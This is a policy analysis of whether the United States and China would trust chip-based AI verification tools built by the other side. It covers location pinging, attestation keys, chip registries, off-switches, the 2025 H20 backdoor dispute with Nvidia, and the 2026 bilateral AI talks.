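# Whether Rival States Would Trust AI Verification Tools Built by One Country

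## What would be checked, by whom, and where the United States and China stand

If rival states agreed to limit artificial intelligence, each would need a way to verify that the other was complying. Most proposals start with hardware, because the largest AI models train for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and chips are easier to count and monitor than software, which anyone can copy. American researchers and companies are designing much of the equipment that could monitor the chips. No AI agreement has yet tested whether China or another rival would trust that equipment.

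If the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power, a data centre in Guizhou would have to accept a monitoring feature designed in California. The feature would sit inside each chip and report how much work the chip had done. The data centre's operators would want to know whether it could also copy the model in training and send it abroad, or let someone in Washington switch the chips off. If a data centre in Virginia used the same feature, Chinese officials would receive signed daily reports that no training run had passed the limit. But the company that made the chips also created the keys that sign the reports, and it has to obey American law, so Beijing would have to trust an American firm to report honestly on American compliance.

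In arms control, the host is the party whose facility is inspected, and the inspector is the party that checks it. (Some papers on AI call them the Prover and the Verifier.) The operators in Guizhou lack what arms controllers call certification, the host's assurance that a device is safe and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. The officials in Beijing lack authentication, the inspector's assurance that the device measures and reports truthfully. A backdoor, which is a hidden function that lets someone spy on or control a device or falsify its output, would defeat either assurance, because it could leak the host's secrets or give the inspector a false all-clear.

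A verification mechanism is any device, record or procedure that a party uses to check compliance. It is unilateral if one state or its firms design and build it, with no part in the design for the other side. With a unilateral American mechanism, China would have more doubts than the United States, both as host in Guizhou and as inspector in Virginia. The United States would have less to worry about, but a Chinese host would have the chips in its own building and could try to tamper with them. In a jointly designed mechanism, both sides agree on the specification, and both can examine the parts or build them. This makes the doubts more even, but each side also learns exactly how the device works, and so perhaps how to cheat it.

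### Four kinds of mechanism

Location verification checks where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,500 kilometres from the server. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it look closer only by giving a copy of the chip's secret key to a machine near the server.

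A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Its usefulness depends on its coverage. A registry of American exports would leave out every chip that China makes for itself, and any registry leaves out chips that nobody declared.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The chip signs with a secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public record, which usually comes from the manufacturer. The key is a root of trust, meaning that every later security check depends on it. Whoever controls the key can sign a false report that passes the inspector's check.

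External monitoring devices, such as network taps, sit outside the chip. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable so that inspectors can compare it with what the host declared. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the declared work on other machines to see whether it gives the same result (recomputation). Several designs for AI data centres that both sides could accept use external devices because they need not come from the chip's maker.

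### Export enforcement and treaty verification

The United States is also pursuing some of this technology as a way to enforce its restrictions on which AI chips American companies may sell to China. Smugglers evade those restrictions, and a chip that reported its own location would make smuggling harder. The Chip Security Act, American legislation on location checks for exported chips, is based on this reasoning. Such proposals were part of the background to China's dispute with the chipmaker Nvidia over its H20 chip.

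A tool that serves one of the two uses may not serve the other, though people often discuss them together as if it would. The hardware may well be identical, but almost everything else differs.

Export enforcement does not need the consent of the restricted country. The United States sets the rule, receives the reports and decides how to respond to a breach. It can also change the rule when it likes. It had eased some controls, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, by the time of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, as a contributor noted in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In November it tightened them again.

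Under an agreement, both governments have accepted the limit and both have to open their facilities, so inspectors need access to data centres in Virginia as much as in Guizhou. Knowing a chip's location is also much less useful to the inspector, because a chip can be where its licence allows and still be used for a forbidden training run. The inspector therefore has to learn something about how chips are used, which is what hosts most want to keep secret.

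The host's motives change too. A company with smuggled chips wants the location check to fail. A government that is keeping an agreement wants its rival to believe that it is complying, because a rival that suspects cheating has a reason to cheat first. An honest host therefore has some interest in helping the device work, as long as doing so does not reveal too much. A dishonest host, like the smuggler, wants the check to fail, and the inspector cannot tell in advance which kind of host it is facing.

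Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in the AI talks, said on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been few Chinese orders for it as China tried to build up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A verification feature built into Nvidia's exports would miss all the chips China makes itself. An export control office can accept that because it deals with American products, but it would leave a serious gap in a treaty. Filling the gap would mean putting some mechanism on chips that Chinese firms design, and the Americans would then be the ones who had to wonder about backdoors.

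Reusing export-control tools could still save time, because if chips with location checks were already in data centres, an agreement would not have to wait years for new hardware. But the host country would already know that the tools were designed to enforce export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen and talked about AI safety. If the United States had offered China location-reporting chips that week, a Chinese official could reasonably have asked whether they were meant to enforce the export controls or to verify a safety agreement. Inspecting the chips would not have answered the question, because the same location report can go to a treaty body or to a prosecutor.

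### The government talks of 2026

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, called the gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents with advanced AI systems.

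During President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the United States and China agreed to restart talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. The protocol he had in mind concerned best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). That is far from arms control, because it mainly addresses the threat from third parties such as criminals or terrorists. Each state might want to know how well the other guards its models, but neither has promised the other that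 it will build less.

Over the summer the governments planned a session for September, with Bessent leading the American delegation, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. The session took place in the United States as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry called it their first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 24 September Xi told Trump at the White House that the two AI powers should each play to their strengths rather than put up defences against each other, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

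At the end of Xi's visit, both governments published a short text on AI announcing a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their slightly different versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also put the next round in November.

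The incident channel is the most concrete thing the talks have produced, but much about it is still open. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), by the middle of that month neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An incident channel also works without verification, so each side has to trust what the other reports and trust that its silence means nothing has gone wrong.

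Some on the Chinese side seem to want more than that. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what the November talks might cover, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that specific questions would wait for November. The commentary proposed common grades of AI risk and an exchange that would include more countries. It also called for binding rules on which incidents a side must report, how fast it must report them, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to. A penalty for failing to report would require verification, because somebody would have to establish that an unreported incident had occurred. The commentary did not propose a way to do this.

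American officials have been wary of anything that looks like an institution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. This position makes a joint inspectorate with its own staff hard to imagine under this administration, though it need not rule out a device that two governments design together.

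When a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, a foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised the agenda as sharing testing methods and the alert channel. A fuller copy of the same story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods is useful, but each government would still test its own models.

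Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The accounts of what they agreed on AI vary a good deal:

- Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the report by China's state news agency, had Xi calling for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The "action plan" that the two sides agreed to draw up concerns the relationship as a whole, not AI.
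- Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- The next day Trump told reporters that the two had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, as the Russian state agency reported in Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).
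- Bessent went furthest. In the CNBC interview that AsiaOne carried, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

Bessent's version is the closest thing to a limit that anyone has announced, but its scope is uncertain. In the same interview, he spoke of "any military decisions" and of only "major" military operations, and the Chinese report contains no military commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It would also be a strange first case for the mechanisms described above, because knowing where a chip is, or even what software it runs, does not show whether an officer made the decision to fire.

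As of 5 December, it is unclear from public accounts whether the dialogue due in November took place. The presidents discussed AI, but neither the Chinese report nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, officials may have met without announcing it, or the session may have been delayed.

None of the texts published since May provides for verification. They include no inspections, declarations of chips or data centres, or monitoring equipment, and they set no limit on computing power or training that such equipment could check. China has therefore never had to accept or refuse an American verification tool in negotiations, nor has the United States had to say whether it would let Chinese inspectors examine one. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit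 in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

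## Security analysis: what each side would have to believe about the other's device

What each government would need to believe before relying on its rival's equipment depends mostly on who built the device and whose facility it is in. For the data centres in Guizhou and Virginia there are four combinations:

| Builder | Facility | Host | Inspector | Missing assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Guizhou | China | United States | China lacks certification |
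| United States | Virginia | United States | China | China lacks authentication |
| China | Virginia | United States | China | The United States lacks certification |
| China | Guizhou | China | United States | The United States lacks authentication |

The side that did not build the device always has the main doubts. A host in that position fears leaks or damage, and an inspector fears false reports.

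The builder has a smaller worry, that the host will tamper with the device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 overview of the available tools, assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. A state with that budget could take apart many devices while looking for a way to fool one.

A device can satisfy one party and be useless to the other. A box that shows a green light regardless of what happens in the data centre is safe for the host but gives the inspector no evidence. A camera that streams every screen in the building would give the inspector excellent evidence, but no host would allow it.

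Often the same feature helps one side and hurts the other. An inspector would like the device to encrypt its reports, so that the host cannot study them for ways to cheat. The host would like to read every report before it leaves the building, in case it contains more than the agreement allows. One compromise is to sign the report without encrypting it, so that the host can read it but cannot alter it without spoiling the signature. Even that leaves a gap. Many signature schemes use a random number, and a dishonest builder can hide a few bits of stolen data in the choice of number. (Schemes that allow only one valid signature per message close this particular gap.)

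A single American design would leave China with both doubts, as inspector and as host. If each country put its own devices in the other's data centres, both inspectors would trust their readings but both hosts would be uneasy. That would at least treat the two countries equally, although both might refuse. If each country monitored itself with its own equipment, both hosts would be comfortable but neither inspector could rely on the readings.

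*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that mechanisms probably differ greatly in how hard it is to hide a backdoor in them. They probably also differ greatly in how they depend on whoever operates them.

### Location verification

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this a challenge-response protocol. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record the reply in advance. The server measures the round-trip time *t*. With the speed of light written as *c*, the distance *d* to the chip obeys

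*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Suppose an American firm has a licence to ship a chip to a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia just across the water from Singapore. A server in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the signal covered at most 600 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

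A fast reply proves that something is close, but if the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the distance limit becomes 3,000 kilometres, which includes both Johor and Shenzhen. Someone may have moved the chip, or the traffic may have taken a detour, so the slow reply proves very little.

With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tried this on a cloud machine, checking its true site and 11 decoy sites around the world against the measured times. The times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the decoys, but not the other two. Internet traffic follows indirect paths and routers give test messages low priority, so the circles are larger than they need to be.

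Engineers can shrink the circles by allowing for the internet's usual slowness. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated plan for building such a system, the servers ping one another across known distances, then fit a curve to estimate the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95% of the measurements falling below it. The plan cites research with median errors under 100 kilometres. But this estimate is statistical, so a host with a faster line than usual can lie outside its circle. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list unused optical fibre and high-speed links among the ways to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The speed-of-light limit still holds in those cases, but it gives larger circles.

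The timing shows the location of the signing key, which need not be in the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This might reassure an American inspector checking chips in Guizhou.

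All this work aims to show which country a chip is in, and for that the plan needs precision of tens to low hundreds of kilometres. An inspector checking an agreement would have the harder task of establishing whether the declared chips are in the declared building or in an undeclared one nearby. The servers would also have to be in China, on Chinese networks, because servers outside the country would be too far away. Hanoi, for example, is about 630 kilometres from Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, so even a perfect measurement from Hanoi would only place a chip in Guiyang within a circle covering a good part of south-west China and northern Vietnam. According to the plan, China's internet filtering and network layout may cause longer delays there, but this is not a problem for catching smugglers, which only requires good measurements in the permitted countries. Verifying a treaty would require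 good measurements in China too.

### Who runs the servers

Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location verification based on communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. *Tracking AI Chips*, the most detailed assessment of the method, recommends a different operator. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote the September 2026 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked whether location checks would help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces American export controls.

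Feldgoise and colleagues compared physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several forms of geolocation. Only physical inspections and pinging, a form of geolocation, met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then compared the cost of those two methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pinging in any scenario, Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* They therefore favour a central pinging system, with some physical inspections to follow up its leads.

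CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald, using an earlier estimate, put it at under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. These sums are tiny beside a large chipmaker's profits, and cost is unlikely to stop either government.

The CSET researchers are more worried about the method's limits, which they think have had too little attention. They expect the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but do not claim it would stop smuggling. The chips also cannot reply until someone has installed them and connected them to a network, as Avellar and Grunewald note, so the system cannot check them in transit or in a warehouse.

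R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 servers for a worldwide network, and notes that some controlled chips lack the secure enclave that would do the signing. CSET preferred to put the signing function in firmware, because ordinary software is less secure and chips already sold cannot get a hardware change. The R Street paper objects that this would open a network path into the enclave and defeat its purpose. That seems too strong as a general claim, because in the plan described above a neighbouring processor relays signed messages, so the enclave need not accept connections from unknown parties. But a Chinese security official, who would not have written the firmware, would worry about the same path.

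CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This makes sense for export enforcement, since Nvidia would otherwise be checking on its own customers. It does nothing to reassure Beijing, because the contractor, though independent of Nvidia, would depend on the Commerce Department for its certificate. The operator could deceive China without touching the chips. It could add a few milliseconds to the times from Guizhou to make an honest host look evasive, or report short times for American chips that had gone elsewhere. There is no obvious neutral candidate either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes finding or creating a body that all the major powers would trust with such authority as extremely difficult.

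The two sides may not need a neutral operator for timing measurements, though. China could put its own servers near the Virginia data centre and the United States could put its own near the one in Guizhou, and each could ignore the other's measurements. Combining the servers into one network would work less well. In the cloud test, one probe out of 169 gave a physically impossible reading because its operator had registered it in the wrong place, and the readings from the other probes easily outweighed it. But if a rival owned half the servers and the two halves disagreed, there would be no majority to show which half was right.

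With separate servers, each inspector could trust the clock, but proving which chip had replied would still depend on a key and on whoever vouches for it.

### Attestation

During manufacture, each chip receives a private key that should never leave it. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. It usually does this with an intermediate key, which it vouches for in turn with its root key. A typical check then goes as follows:

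1. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip computes a short digest of the software it is running and signs the digest and the number together.
3. The inspector checks the signature against the public key in the chip's certificate.
4. The inspector follows the certificate up the chain to the manufacturer's root key.
5. The inspector compares the digest with the manufacturer's list of approved software.
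6. The inspector looks the certificate up in the manufacturer's list of revoked ones.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the right private key signed the message. The inspector has to trust the manufacturer's claims about everything else.

Whoever holds the root key could certify a chip that does not exist. A program on an ordinary server in Virginia could then use the certificate to report every day that the fake chip was idle, while a real chip trained a forbidden model. The manufacturer could also add a doctored version of the monitoring software to the approved list, and Chinese inspectors would see a matching digest and, as with the fake chip, valid signatures.

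Revocation would hurt a Chinese host more. If the manufacturer revoked the certificates for the chips in Guizhou, those chips would start failing their checks even though nothing in the building had changed. Under an agreement, these failures would look like a breach. China could complain, but the evidence that its chips were genuine would be in the manufacturer's own records.

To read the host's data, an attacker with the root key would still need a way to get leaking software onto the chip and a way to get the data out. But manufacturers generally also sign firmware updates, and a chip that accepts any correctly signed update will accept a bad one. A host could refuse updates or examine them first, but it would then be running old firmware with known flaws.

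Even a company that would never do any of this voluntarily might be legally ordered to. Export law already allows the American government to forbid a firm to serve a particular customer, and an order to stop issuing or renewing certificates would only modestly extend that power. An order to hand over records of which chips had reported, and from where, would be even more ordinary. It is less clear whether a court could make a company sign something false. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the security of one iPhone. Apple fought it, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question. Chinese officials are unlikely to want an agreement that depends on how a court would rule next time. Americans would have the same problem with a root key held by Huawei, because China's National Intelligence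 Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work.

China currently bears most of the risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. An attestation scheme that relied on the existing keys would depend largely on a few companies under a single legal system. Taking the chips apart to look for hidden functions is so difficult that it may not help much. Some newer designs try to avoid a shared root of trust.

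### Chip registries

A registry is a list, with no physical or cryptographic safeguards unless someone adds them. Its value depends on who writes the entries and who can check them.

The American proposals assume that an American agency would keep the records. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) suggested that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of serial numbers and owners. BIS would pick chips at random and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that arrived on time could not have been far away, and BIS would then return it.

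Sending chips away for inspection is hard to imagine between rival states, though it is a clever way to catch a reseller in Malaysia. The Chinese government would have to send working chips from its data centres to the American embassy in Beijing. Any competent security officer would refuse to plug them in again after American officials had handled them unsupervised.

The list of declared chips would be sensitive even if nobody touched the chips themselves. It would show a rival how much computing power each laboratory had, where new clusters were growing and which sites would be most worth hacking, sanctioning or, in a war, bombing. It might also expose how the host had acquired the chips. A Chinese company that declared smuggled hardware to an American registry would give prosecutors the serial numbers they need to trace the seller, so a complete declaration would probably require some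 kind of amnesty.

Without one, the gap would be large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. Chinese-designed chips, which would also be missing from an American export list, may be numerous too. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

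China would have the opposite complaint about the same list. If BIS kept the register for both countries, it could leave out a cluster at an American military site and China would have no independent way to notice. Each country could keep its own register and let the other spot-check it, but spot checks can fail too, and a government could deceive inspectors more convincingly than private smugglers could. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

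### Reporting tools and off-switches

The bad devices discussed so far could, at worst, report falsely or leak information. Some proposals would also let a device stop the chip from working. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* separates oversight, which tells the authorities where chips are and how people use them, from rule enforcement, which makes a chip less useful in a forbidden place or for a forbidden purpose. One of its examples of enforcement is offline licensing, where a chip needs a valid licence to keep running. Whoever issues the licences can shut down a data centre by not renewing them.

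A host risks much more from a device that can shut down its chips than from one that only reports on them. The host can dispute a false report by producing logs, inviting inspectors or asking for a second measurement. But a false shutdown takes effect before the host can dispute it, and in a crisis the inspector might be tempted to cause one deliberately. The inspector gains much less from an off-switch than the host risks. Export officials value an off-switch because they have few other ways to reach a smuggled chip in China. But a party to an agreement can already respond to cheating by no longer keeping to the limit itself, so it only needs to find out in time.

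Supporters of location checks in the United States say that they want only the reporting kind. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, writes that pinging creates no backdoors or kill switches and would reveal nothing about the models a chip is training. That is true of pinging alone, but the plan for building the system also suggests that chips could slow down or deactivate after failed checks, once tests have shown the method to be reliable. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 study on which the plan builds, raised the possibility that regulators would one day lock or throttle noncompliant chips remotely.

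The Chip Security Act may not settle the matter either. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 defines a chip security mechanism as any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Both on-site audits and pinging would qualify. Congress has been negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, whose final text Rehman expected in December.

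If the maker can update the firmware, it could also turn a reporting tool into an off-switch later. A Chinese host would therefore have to trust every future update as well as the device as delivered. Chinese authorities have already alleged that Nvidia's chips carry such hidden functions.

### When a suspect device is still worth having

To use a verification device, a state needs to expect that the agreement, with the device, will leave it better off than it would be without the agreement. It does not need to trust the device, so China and the United States would not necessarily have to reject each other's devices.

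A rough calculation shows how this could work. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose that China values real American restraint at 100 and that its own restraint would cost it 40. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the Americans will keep to a limit that the device monitors. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that the device contains a backdoor that someone will use, which would do harm worth 100. Then

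net gain = (0.8 × 100) − 40 − (0.2 × 100) = 20

China would be better off accepting a device that it gives a one-in-five chance of being used against it. With the other numbers fixed, it should accept until that chance reaches 40%. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Expected value of American restraint | Cost of own restraint | Expected harm from device | Net gain |
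|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Chance of a harmful backdoor is 50% | 80 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Device can disable chips, so a backdoor does harm of 300 | 80 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Chance that the Americans comply is only 50% | 50 | 40 | 20 | −10 |

The off-switch turns a good deal into a bad one for China, even though China is no more suspicious than before. With harm at 300, the highest acceptable chance of a backdoor falls from 40% to about 13%. In the last row, the device in Guizhou is no more dangerous than at the start, but the deal fails because China doubts the reports from Virginia. A negotiator who addressed only the fear of spying could therefore still lose the agreement.

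Whether China should accept a suspect device depends as much on the alternative as on the device. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would allow them to reopen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shutdown raises China's loss from its own restraint to 90 and the chance of American compliance to 95%. China's net gain is then 5 with no device and no backdoor, compared with 20 with the suspect device, so the device is still the better choice.

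The sum leaves out some things that would make acceptance harder. Its terms are not independent, because a more intense rivalry makes a state value its rival's restraint more and also makes that rival more likely to abuse a device. If the Americans cheated, China could also end up worse off than with no agreement, because it would have held back while its rival continued. The officials who decide may also not weigh gains and losses this way, since they will be blamed if they approve a device that turns out to be bugged, while nobody can prove that a refusal was a mistake.

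However, a backdoor is useful only until someone finds it. If the builder also values the agreement, it has a reason to leave the device clean, or at least not to use a backdoor, because discovery would end the rival's restraint. The host can also reduce the harm by inspecting and limiting everything that leaves the building. If this halved the harm from 100 to 50, the device would be worth accepting with up to an 80% chance of a backdoor.

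A state might still reject a device that passes this test if it expected a better offer. China, for example, could want an agreement but refuse an American design in the hope of helping to design the next one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that joint development could increase both trust in a mechanism and the chance that anyone uses it. It also warns that joint work on hardware could require each side to share chip details it would rather keep from a rival.

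## How China has responded to American chip controls

China has already had to decide what to do about American chips that its officials suspected of having hidden functions. This is the closest thing so far to a test of how Beijing would treat a verification mechanism, but it is weak evidence because the decision arose in a trade dispute and the United States was not offering to accept any limits in return.

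### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, limiting its performance to satisfy American export rules, and sold hundreds of thousands. The Commerce Department stopped the sales anyway in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

That spring Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he was planning a bill that would require regulators to write rules for tracking chips after their sale. The rules would also have to stop a chip from starting up if it lacked a proper export licence. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

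Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the bill would have required chipmakers to include location verification before exporting their chips. According to CSIS, the draft contained no mandatory kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. But Representative Foster had already publicly proposed chips that would not start without the US government's permission.

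In July the Trump administration lifted its ban on Nvidia selling the H20. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision, saying that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could hold back Huawei. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) describes the negative reaction to this in China, where the commerce ministry denied ever having asked for the ban to end.

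On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, warned that foreign companies might build backdoors into chips, devices and software. It said a manufacturer could send a signal to turn on a microphone or retrieve data. It suggested people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems instead. The same week, the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location verification "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern".

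On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

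A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs thought the largest likely fine for Nvidia was 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The company had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review. When the American memory chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them too.

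Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Within a week, it also argued that chips should never have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers would find and use them. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," the company wrote (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This argument was partly aimed at Washington, where some policymakers and commentators had been asking for kill switches.

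Neither side offered much evidence. The regulator named no flaw, described no test and did not identify the American experts it cited. Nvidia offered only its assurance, and it probably could not have offered more within a day, because it is difficult to prove that a chip has no hidden function.

The regulator also conflated two claims. A chip with a secret key and updatable firmware has most of what a tracking system needs, which is roughly what Foster had said. That doesn't mean Nvidia had secretly put such a system, let alone an off-switch, into the H20. The bill had not even moved through Congress, so it was evidence of what some Americans wanted future chips to do. Still, that may have been enough to make a security official hesitate to buy hundreds of thousands of chips.

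### From the H20 to the H200

The authorities then told Chinese AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

In December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a 25% fee. The following month the Commerce Department began to review H200 exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The offer did not cover Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and the coming Rubin, as Newsday noted.

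The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 they had bought no chips because the Chinese authorities would not let them, according to Brookings. Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to try and develop their own". By December Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

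Brookings suggests four reasons for the refusal, and none of them is a backdoor:

- China wants its own advanced chip industry and will put up with somewhat weaker AI models while it builds one.
- After the H20, officials expected the United States to cut off the H200 as soon as Chinese companies had come to depend on it.
- They think that Chinese companies can manage without American chips by designing models and hardware more cleverly.
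- They care more about spreading good AI through the economy than about having the best model.

The first reason has a precedent outside the chip industry. In the early 2000s China refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, even though their networks were better than that of UnionPay, a new Chinese company. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024, by which time UnionPay had caught up.

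### The Chip Security Act reaches the defence bill

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for every advanced chip exported from the United States. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

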